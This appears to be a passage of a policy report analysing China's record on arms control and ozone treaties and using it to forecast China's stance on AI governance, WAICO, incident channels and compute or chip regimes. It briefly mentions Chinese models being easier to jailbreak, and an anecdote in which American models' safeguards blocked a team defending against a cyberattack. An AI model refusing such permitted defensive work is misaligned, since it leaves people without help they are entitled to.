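Adaptation is also hard to test, because almost any decision can look like a response to changed incentives. Testing it requires stating beforehand what China wants. If China cared only about military advantage, it should have supported a permanent NPT in 1995. If Sha Zukang's account is accurate, the wishes of developing countries helped decide China's position, and social influence explains that better than adaptation does.

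### What changed between two ozone offers

China refused the 1987 terms and accepted the 1990 terms, which differed mainly by including the fund and a stronger promise of technology. China presented its proposal for a fund in Helsinki in May 1989, a month before the Tiananmen killings, so the isolation that followed cannot have prompted the demand.

China's conduct matches what Kastner and colleagues call hold-up, because other countries needed China in the Protocol enough to pay for its entry. Adaptation also predicts that China would join once the cost of joining fell, but it does not explain why other countries agreed to lower that cost.

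Joining weakened China's bargaining position. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought rich countries had slowed their payments once developing countries ratified. In 1996 the Chinese government said it would meet the Protocol's requirements provided "sufficient funds are made available". It was still trying to use its compliance as leverage, although leaving would have exposed its exporters to the trade ban.

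Payment explains only part of China's ozone policy. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the dominant incentive, but also credit China's wish to look responsible and the environmental agency's wish for more authority. The long dispute over methyl bromide took place under the same treaty and fund, which supports Weiss and Wallace's point that China's position depends on which domestic interests an agreement affects.

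### Why China signed the test ban but refuses warhead limits

China accepted the test ban but not a limit on warheads, though both would restrict its nuclear forces and nobody offered to pay it for either. American leverage does not explain the difference. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to shame China into joining nuclear talks, but the attempt "went nowhere", according to *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that such pressure only confirms China's belief that arms control is a political tool.

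Shame seems to have worked better in 1996, when the pressure came from China's Asian neighbours and most of the developing world, than in 2020, when it came mainly from the United States. Gill and Medeiros add that signing the test ban meant living up to decades of Chinese statements in favour of disarmament. Refusing warhead limits embarrasses China less, because it has always said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

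Even in the 1990s, disapproval had little effect while China still needed tests. At the end of 1995, China opposed a UN General Assembly resolution urging an end to nuclear testing. Adaptation explains why China stopped testing only when the essential work was nearly complete, and social influence helps explain why the weapons designers lost the argument for more tests.

The two agreements also differ in how much they would reveal. A limit on warheads would expose forces that China hides to protect them. Gallagher notes that Chinese experts regard verification as an "integral part" of arms control treaties but may reject the same openness when a treaty does not require it. This distinction explains China's dislike of voluntary disclosure better than its refusal of a binding limit with inspections. Secrecy and an unfinished build-up are both good reasons for that refusal, and the record does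 not show which matters more.

Learning is the least convincing explanation for these decisions. If Chinese leaders had come to see limits on their own weapons as good for security, they should have signed more treaties of that kind after the test ban, but they have signed none. Learning explains more about nuclear exports, where officials came to accept that the spread of the bomb was dangerous and then wrote detailed export controls.

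### Where American leverage worked

China promised to give up new nuclear cooperation with Iran but kept building reactors for Pakistan. If China had become more worried about the dangers of proliferation, both relationships should have changed. The difference makes more sense if China valued Pakistan as a partner against India more than anything Washington was offering.

The missile pledges fit Medeiros's account better, since the United States offered China something each time. They also fit the bargaining theory, because China had leverage as well as the United States. No missile export regime could work well while China sold missiles freely, and China used that position to win a concession for almost every promise. Kastner and colleagues label China's non-proliferation policy as a whole "acceptance", which suits the NPT, since it was working without China, but not the missile pledges.

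The cases suggest that money and sanctions mattered most when an agreement threatened trade or industrial profits. International standing mattered more when nobody was paying China to join, as with the test ban and its decision to join the NPT when France did. None of these has persuaded China to give up weapons it still thought essential.

### Keeping the agreements

China's reasons for joining an agreement do not reliably predict how well it complies. The Multilateral Fund paid Chinese industry to give up CFCs, but some companies went back to them. China was not paid to stop nuclear testing, yet it has carried out no known full-scale test since 1996, although the United States accuses it of smaller ones. Compliance has been better where the central government directly controls the activity and worse where companies can profit from breaking the rules. Vague wording made the missile pledges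 especially easy to evade. Detection also mattered, since China cracked down on illegal CFC-11 only after foreign scientists and campaigners found it.

### Why the evidence is thin

The table has only 11 cases, but its five conditions could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent. The cases also influenced one another. The same ministries handled both ozone offers, for example, and many of the same diplomats worked on the chemical weapons and test ban talks. Classifying the cases also involves judgement. Somebody who counted Japan's frozen grants as a serious penalty would give less weight to social influence in the test ban decision.

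The Chinese archives that could settle these questions are closed, so the main studies rely heavily on interviews from a short period. The interviews for the ozone study took place in 1997. According to Olson, Johnston interviewed officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001, all of them anonymous. Medeiros spent ten months of 2000 in Beijing as a guest of the Institute of American Studies, whose staff helped arrange many of his meetings.

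Each author may therefore have found the influence that their contacts knew best. Diplomats who spent years in Geneva could describe how it felt to be isolated there, and specialists on the United States were well placed to notice American pressure. Few of them had seen the top leaders make the final decision. Officials also have reason to say that China acted out of responsibility, and foreign negotiators have reason to credit their own efforts.

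Timing also makes the explanations hard to tell apart. Between 1989 and 1997 China faced diplomatic isolation, the Soviet Union collapsed, the superpowers reduced their arsenals, and China's foreign trade and community of arms control experts grew. Many of the treaties were new as well. Every explanation predicts that China would join more agreements in those years, so the increase does not favor one over the others. Cases from outside the period are more useful. For instance, China joined the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, which shows that it did not need to be isolated to join undemanding agreements.

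China was also much weaker in the 1990s, when it wanted foreign reactors, Japanese loans and customers for its satellite launches, and other countries could withhold them. Meier and Staack say that Beijing has since abandoned its earlier restraint and is shaping the global security order. Offers and threats on the scale of the 1990s would have less effect today. China's concern about its standing may have lasted better as a motive, though a more powerful China can also withstand more disapproval.

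### Revisions since 2025

Wu's recent work challenges the view that China learned to value arms control in the 1990s. He traces China's habit of putting military development first to American nuclear threats in the 1950s, a Soviet threat in 1969, and its belief that the superpowers restricted nuclear testing only after they had done enough of their own. He wants China to begin "nuclear learning" and to see reducing the risk of war as an interest it shares with other nuclear powers. If he is right, decades of meetings trained Chinese experts without changing the government's core beliefs.

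The growth of China's arsenal supports him. Johnston wrote in 1996 that China could double or triple its nuclear force, and that its commitment to arms control was one factor that would decide whether it did. In 2019, Gallagher wrote that China had still not undertaken a major build-up, which she attributed partly to its limited view of what nuclear weapons are for. Wu cites estimates that the stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. The treaties China had joined did not prohibit this growth, which happened despite any restraint its officials had learned.

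Wu recommends that the United States limit its own strategic weapons, accept that China can retaliate against it and stop trying to embarrass Beijing. This advice would suit Beijing, and pressure doesn't always backfire: China has made concessions on exports under pressure, though these concerned sales to other countries. Wu is more persuasive about China's own deterrent, where American pressure has achieved very little.

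In December, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) published an analysis connecting Wu's argument to China's latest arms control white paper. The white paper stresses the "vast differences" between the nuclear powers' forces, policies and security environments, which gives China a reason to reject rules designed for the United States and Russia. Zhao reported in 2024 that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise political relations with Washington before dealing with nuclear issues. Medeiros had found a similar attitude to export pledges, and China now seems to take the same attitude to talks about its own forces.

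Other recent work concerns the party's security at home and the institutions China is building abroad. APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, an account of a Stanford seminar, describes a forthcoming book in which Weiss examines how domestic politics and the regime's insecurity shape China's foreign ambitions. Columbia SIPA's *Sino-centric Multilateralism* (February 2026) compares China's stated principles with the organisations and initiatives it has supported since the 1990s, including the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group with Russia and Central Asian states. It finds "clear coordination and consistency" among them.

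These institutions could change the bargaining that Kastner and colleagues describe. As China gains forums of its own, it has better alternatives to rules written by others and less reason to accept them. But China also has to attract members to those forums, which gives smaller countries some leverage.

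## China's commitments on AI, 2023 to 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is one of these new forums. Its founding agreement is the only treaty among China's AI commitments. China's other AI promises since 2023 appear in summit declarations, UN resolutions, company pledges and understandings with the United States, none of which is binding in international law.

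The legal form of these commitments is a poor guide to how strict they are. The WAICO agreement requires almost nothing of the companies that build AI, while the strictest promise came from one company, which could drop it at any time.

### Summit declarations

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and encouraged developers to be open about how they test for dangerous abilities, but the declaration did not require any government to regulate AI. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help test new models before release, but no Chinese ministry or company joined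 them.

Ministers went a little further in Seoul in May 2024, saying they intended to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. China attended but did not sign. The next statement, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such plan and dealt more with access to AI, jobs and energy use. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. In Delhi a year later, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration made up of voluntary initiatives.

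A separate series of summits deals with military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined about 60 countries in a general call for responsible use. It has not endorsed either of the texts from later summits.

| Summit | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military AI) | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
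| Seoul (ministers' statement) | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul (military AI) | September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Paris | February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| A Coruña (military AI) | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Delhi | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Beijing criticised the civilian summits for neglecting developing countries' priorities, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026), but it still endorsed three of the four civilian declarations. It declined the fourth, which included a call for governments to work out how much risk is too much. A single refusal is weak evidence of a motive, and signing would not have committed China to any particular threshold.

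China signed the Paris statement on AI without waiting for the United States, though it had waited before joining the treaties that limited its own weapons. It had less reason to wait this time because the statement did not limit anything China was doing. On military AI, China has asked for a mechanism that includes every country, and says the UN should be the main place to discuss it.

### Proposals and votes at the UN

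Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The version that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. It also calls for AI to stay under human control and for testing based on levels of risk, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes two of the initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a global public good, as the groundwork for WAICO.

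These principles leave each government to decide what testing or human control means. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A foreign government may therefore agree with Beijing on the phrase but mean something quite different by it.

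In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311 without a vote. It urges richer countries to help poorer ones acquire AI skills and infrastructure. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite against American export controls. The United States nevertheless joined more than 140 countries in sponsoring it, and China had sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March. Neither text was binding, so each government could support the other's without committing itself to much.

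China has since won support from other countries on the subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China and Zambia chair a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI training and cooperation. Carnegie sees China's UN activity partly as a sign that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the organisation. If Beijing does believe this, it is overconfident. China attracts wider support when it offers training than when it complains about Washington, and its 2021 resolution against export restrictions won the support of fewer than half of the countries taking part.

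The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. One is a panel of 40 scientists, with no more than two from any country, that summarises research on AI without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet each year. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. China supported them, while the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members.

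The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open models as a way to reduce inequality, according to Reuters, as cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The two positions are closer than they sound, because neither side asked developers to accept an international limit.

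Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the UN bodies cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) records a discussion of the summer's meetings in which participants generally agreed that AI needs independent evaluators in addition to the existing government safety institutes. China's UN commitments do not require its companies to admit independent evaluators.

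### Company pledges

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, made the most demanding promise of any Chinese developer. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, defining which severe risks would be intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do as a model approached the threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

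Zhipu did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether its models have reached one. The pledge has no penalty for companies that break it, and the Chinese government did not sign it or promise to enforce it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to maintain teams that manage safety risks, test their models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, and tell users what the models can and cannot do. The commitments cover more companies than the Seoul pledge and more of their daily work, but they contain no equivalent of its promise to stop, so a company can keep all of them and still release a dangerous model.

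In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework with the kind of thresholds that Zhipu had promised. It sets yellow lines as warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one. Other companies are not required to use the framework.

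DeepSeek included safety test results in a September 2025 article in *Nature* about its R1 model, eight months after releasing the model. The article informed users but came too late to help outsiders judge whether the release was safe.

Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" than comparable Western ones, meaning that users could more easily get round their safeguards and obtain harmful answers. The comparison suggests that promising to test a model is not enough to make it safe, though it does not prove that Chinese companies broke their pledges, which set no minimum score.

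### Understandings with the United States

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first official talks on AI. The clearest result came that November in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement names a specific act, the decision to use nuclear weapons, that neither government should hand over to AI. It creates no inspections, and these would be hard to devise because outsiders cannot easily see how a government uses software in its nuclear command. It also covers only the final decision, so either military could let AI detect an apparent attack or recommend a response and still claim to have kept the promise. It does not affect commercial developers.

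The AI talks lapsed under President Trump. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an official who had worked on the talks urged the incoming administration to continue them but found it uninterested. That changed in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a powerful new model that alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI like those the two countries already had in other fields.

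Chips were also a concern at that meeting. Fudan University describes American export controls on advanced processors as a central issue between the two sides. China therefore had commercial reasons to keep talking about AI, in addition to any worry it had about accidents.

By July the two governments planned formal talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. A warning system would need such definitions so that each government knows which models and incidents to report.

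An emergency channel would let one government warn the other or ask about a suspicious event, but it would not stop a company from training or releasing the model that caused the problem.

### The agreement that created WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

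SESEC counts thirteen of the original signatories in Asia, including Russia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among them. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, and *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

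SESEC lists all 37 countries as members, but the agreement takes effect only after three countries ratify it. A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the 37 have nearly half the world's population and territory. China accounts for a large part of both. India sent officials to the accompanying conference but did not sign. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but his country is not on the list either.

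#### What members agree to do

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the WAICO agreement sets out four aims: to develop AI that benefits people and is available to all, to expand cooperation, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address its risks together. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and tasks it with matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, helping train people, encouraging joint research and open-source software, and working with the UN. WAICO is also supposed to "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards.

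None of the provisions he describes requires a member to test a model, report an accident, license a developer or admit an inspector. The agreement lists safety among its aims but sets no standard governments could use to judge whether their companies' models are safe enough. The OPCW, by contrast, started with a list of banned activities and the right to send inspectors.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might later adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. The tasks in Article 3 are a weak basis for this, because members that agree to coordinate their rules have not agreed to obey rules adopted by a majority. They would probably have to explicitly accept WAICO's power to bind them.

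#### Votes and money

A Council of all member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of members must attend. The Council tries to reach consensus first, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

If all 29 original signatories ratify, at least 20 must attend, and if exactly 20 attend and vote, 14 can pass a decision. Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds. He also warns that if only three countries had ratified, two could meet and a single vote could decide. One vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority, so this could happen only if the other country abstained and abstentions did not count.

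This voting rule gives China no veto, so the other members could outvote it. But China will have more influence than its one vote gives it, because it hosts the headquarters, supplies much of the technology and is likely to supply much of the money. A government that hopes for Chinese training or computing power will think carefully before voting against China.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Union is the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also consider how rich each country is. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the donations do not distort its aims. An AI developer could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates AI rules. How these arrangements work in practice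 will depend largely on the financial regulations, which the Council still has to write.

Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member can leave with a year's notice. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can admit an applicant, unlike in the supplier groups. This rule suits a founder that wants to recruit widely.

#### What China offers the other members

China's most concrete promises at the launch were to help other countries. According to Caixin Global (2026), Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries. The training places come to about 1,000 a year, or fewer than 30 per country if only the 37 signatories shared them.

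Other countries need such help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in the world, with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A government that cannot afford to build its own AI may value a cheap model it can download more than a vote in the Council.

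Blablová describes WAICO as mostly bringing together work that China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the use of Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, takes WAICO more seriously. He argues that training officials and setting standards gradually change what governments consider normal, and that members may then promote Chinese practices elsewhere.

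Both effects would take years to appear. The evidence so far better supports Blablová's view, because WAICO has a founding agreement and a list of Chinese aid offers but no standards of its own. Caster's concern would become more pressing if members began copying China's speech controls along with its technical rules.

### Outside the American supply chain

While China recruits members for WAICO, the United States is organising a group that excludes China. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing equipment for AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Britain. India joined in February 2026 and stayed out of WAICO five months later.

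Washington wants the partnership to make countries less dependent on rivals and more likely to buy American technology. At the Delhi summit Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. In June 2026 it briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models.

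Xi criticised this approach in Shanghai. He accused other governments of "overstretching" national security and urged countries to oppose putting one country's security above others'. China had earlier made much the same complaint about supplier groups for missiles and chemicals. The argument has some force, since a poorer country can lose access to technology over a dispute it has no part in.

Chinese technology also carries risks. India's World quotes Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who describes China's policy as open to spreading its own capabilities but not to the free movement of goods or information. Chatham House relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. If China stopped those downloads, a government that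 chose Chinese AI to escape American restrictions could lose access to new versions, though it could keep running any model it had already downloaded.

### What actually limits Chinese developers

Zhipu's Seoul pledge is the only one of these commitments that would require a Chinese company to abandon a model, and it depends on thresholds that the company did not publish on time. The 2024 industry commitments call for companies to run tests, but each company decides what to do with the results. The statement on nuclear weapons limits the armed forces. The summit declarations, UN resolutions and WAICO agreement do not restrict what developers build or sell.

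Chinese companies do face binding rules from their own government. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required them to use lawfully obtained training data and remove illegal content. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The regulator can order a service to stop, which no international body has the power to do.

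China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in a technical document issued in February 2024. A company needs at least 2,000 questions to check what its model produces. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label text, images, sound and video made by AI.

These rules were written mainly to control information. Prohibited content includes attacks on the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass an assessment by refusing political questions and still help somebody carry out a cyberattack, unless the assessors also tested for that.

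The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model for its own research without the assessment that a public chatbot needs, even if the model is more dangerous than the chatbot. The measures also do not cover releasing model weights only to users abroad, although other Chinese laws may apply.

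In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and does not forbid companies from training models that could pose these dangers.

If Beijing stopped foreigners from downloading model weights, that rule would constrain Chinese developers more than any promise China has made abroad. It would also work against WAICO's aim of building an open-source ecosystem and remove the open access that has made Chinese AI attractive to many of the countries that signed.

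## What the record predicts about AI rules

No international rule has yet required China to stop a laboratory from training an AI model, so forecasts of its response have to rest on older agreements. The table applies the conditions that mattered in those cases to three possible AI agreements: a promise among countries to warn each other of incidents, a UN treaty that limits dangerous training and requires inspections, and a supplier group that controls exports of chips or model weights.

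| Condition | Incident warnings | UN treaty on training | Supplier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what China is doing | No | Yes: its largest training runs | Chips: little, since China mainly buys them; weights: yes, its open models |
| Material reward | None offered | None offered | None offered |
| Penalty for staying out | None | Depends on the text | Chips: lost supply, which US controls already impose |
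| Support among developing countries | Not needed between two states | Uncertain | Little |
| Special status | Equality with the United States | Possible | Only if China is a founder |
| United States accepts the same limit | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| China has finished its essential work | Not affected | No | No |

### Warning each other of incidents

Part of this agreement already exists. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Both governments announced a channel within days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. By mid-November neither government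 had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

China will probably open the channel, because the channel sets no limits and treats China as the equal of the United States. The closest precedent is China's agreement with Russia on missile launch warnings, which lets either side withhold a warning in "exceptional cases". China is likely to want the same freedom here. It would probably refuse to report on military systems or to let American officials investigate an incident in a Chinese laboratory.

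China is much less certain to use the channel to report its own failures. In the CFC-11 case, the government disputed outsiders' evidence before admitting the problem, and it may not have known about the illegal factories. It could also be unaware of an accident that an AI company hid, so the value of a promise between governments depends on the reporting rules each one imposes at home.

Disputes over Taiwan could also disrupt cooperation on AI. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island, and it could stop answering AI alerts for the same reason, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

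China has accepted a similarly undemanding promise about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He doesn't mention any way to check this.

### A UN treaty on dangerous training

Most designs for such a treaty limit the computing power used to train a model, because outsiders can measure that more easily than danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing training runs above a ceiling through limits built into chips, a register of chip owners and controls on chip production. It notes that regulatory proposals often start at 10²⁵ calculations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT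 for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at twice that. Neither the United States nor China would now accept a ban at that level, so a workable treaty would need a far higher ceiling.

A limit on AI training would stop the leading country first and let others catch up to the same level. That is an advantage for China that the nuclear test ban did not offer, since the ban preserved the American lead in test data. It also gives Washington a reason to oppose the limit.

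Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so experts would have to revise the ceiling regularly. China voted against giving the OPCW new powers over Syria in 2018, and it would probably insist on consensus before anyone lowered an AI ceiling.

China would almost certainly refuse to be bound before the United States, as it did with the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports. While that remains American policy, China can support a training treaty without risk of being bound by one. It has called for biological weapons inspections since 2001, also without risk because the United States opposed them. Chinese support for a draft would therefore be weak evidence that China is willing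 to accept limits.

If the United States did sign, China would probably follow, but only after trying to delay. Before the nuclear test ban, China's weapons scientists could estimate how many more tests they needed. Nobody can say how many AI training runs a country needs, so it is much harder to predict when China would feel ready to stop. It might also hurry through its largest runs during the negotiations, as it did with its last six nuclear tests. China signed the test ban in 1996, just after finishing those tests, so a similar rush wouldn't necessarily mean it was negotiating in bad faith.

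The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that China would accept routine inspections of civilian data centres if the same rules applied to American ones. It would ask for a council to approve any visit to an undeclared site, and for a ban on requests based only on American intelligence. It would try to exclude all military computers from inspection.

Verification methods that reveal little would make agreement easier. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn what it is computing. However, both Chinese and American chips would need this function built in, and Chinese officials would have to believe that it did nothing else.

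### A supplier group for chips or weights

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Many steps in making these chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide. By Belfield's count, each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A similar group for chip suppliers could therefore work without China for now, and China could not demand much in return for joining.

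The safest of these predictions is that China would refuse to join such a group as a customer subject to inspection. It has spent years at the UN opposing export controls that a few rich countries write for everyone else. It would also have allies. Pakistan, which signed the agreement founding WAICO, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

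American policy is giving more countries a grievance. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might reach China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for many American-owned buyers in those countries. Brazil and Indonesia had joined Pakistan in signing the WAICO agreement four months before the rule took effect.

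Model weights are different because Chinese companies release some of the strongest open models. A group that tried to control weights without China would control very little, so China could demand a founding member's vote and a say over the list of what is controlled. It had similar leverage over missile exports in the 1990s and got something in return for almost every promise.

China might want limits on sharing model weights for its own reasons, since its agencies have discussed whether to keep letting foreigners download them. But open models also win China customers and goodwill. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use American models to defend against a cyberattack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, and they used an open Chinese model instead.

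China would most likely write its own licensing rules for model weights, perhaps copying parts of a foreign list as it did with missile and chemical goods. If it joined a supplier group, it would probably ask to exempt models it had already released, much as it kept building reactors in Pakistan under older contracts. That exemption would matter more than it did for reactors, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. These predictions warrant low confidence because China has never helped found a supplier group.

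### What anyone could offer China

The obvious incentive to offer China is access to American chips. According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main requests in September was for the United States to loosen its chip controls. Yet Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chips. Beijing may want better chips than the H200, or it may care more about ending the controls than about any particular product. Either way, an offer of more H200s would achieve little. Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and if he is right, the best chips would still be very valuable to China.

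Rewarding China with chips for limiting AI training would give it the means to do more training. The Multilateral Fund's money did not have this defect, because it paid factories to give up a harmful product.

Rented computing power would be a better reward, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the United States has just restricted this too. Its November rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires data centres in third countries to get a licence before providing significant computing power to any company headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's export control office says the rule prevents companies from using these data centres to evade chip restrictions (BIS, 2026).

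Export restrictions give Washington something to bargain with. It could license computing power for Chinese companies that accepted inspections, as it once licensed satellite launches in return for missile pledges. But the offer would work only if Beijing believed the licences would last, and Morrison Foerster reports predictions that Congress will examine chip policy intensely. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two governments may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade.

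Access to American models would be less tempting, because China has strong models of its own. Offering it would also worry the US government, which accuses Chinese companies of training their models on American ones.

Safety methods may be the easiest thing for rival governments to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that this was possible because both countries gained and the designs were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. They warn that some AI safety techniques also make models more capable, and they consider joint research on verification and shared protocols safer. The United States and China already plan to exchange methods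 for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Exchanging these methods is useful, but hardly enough to persuade a government to give up a training run.

Money would not be enough either. The Multilateral Fund has spent or committed about $4.5 billion across all developing countries since 1991. In 2024, Belfield expected a single leading training run to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. No group of donors is likely to compensate Chinese companies on that scale, especially since China itself lends and gives large sums abroad.

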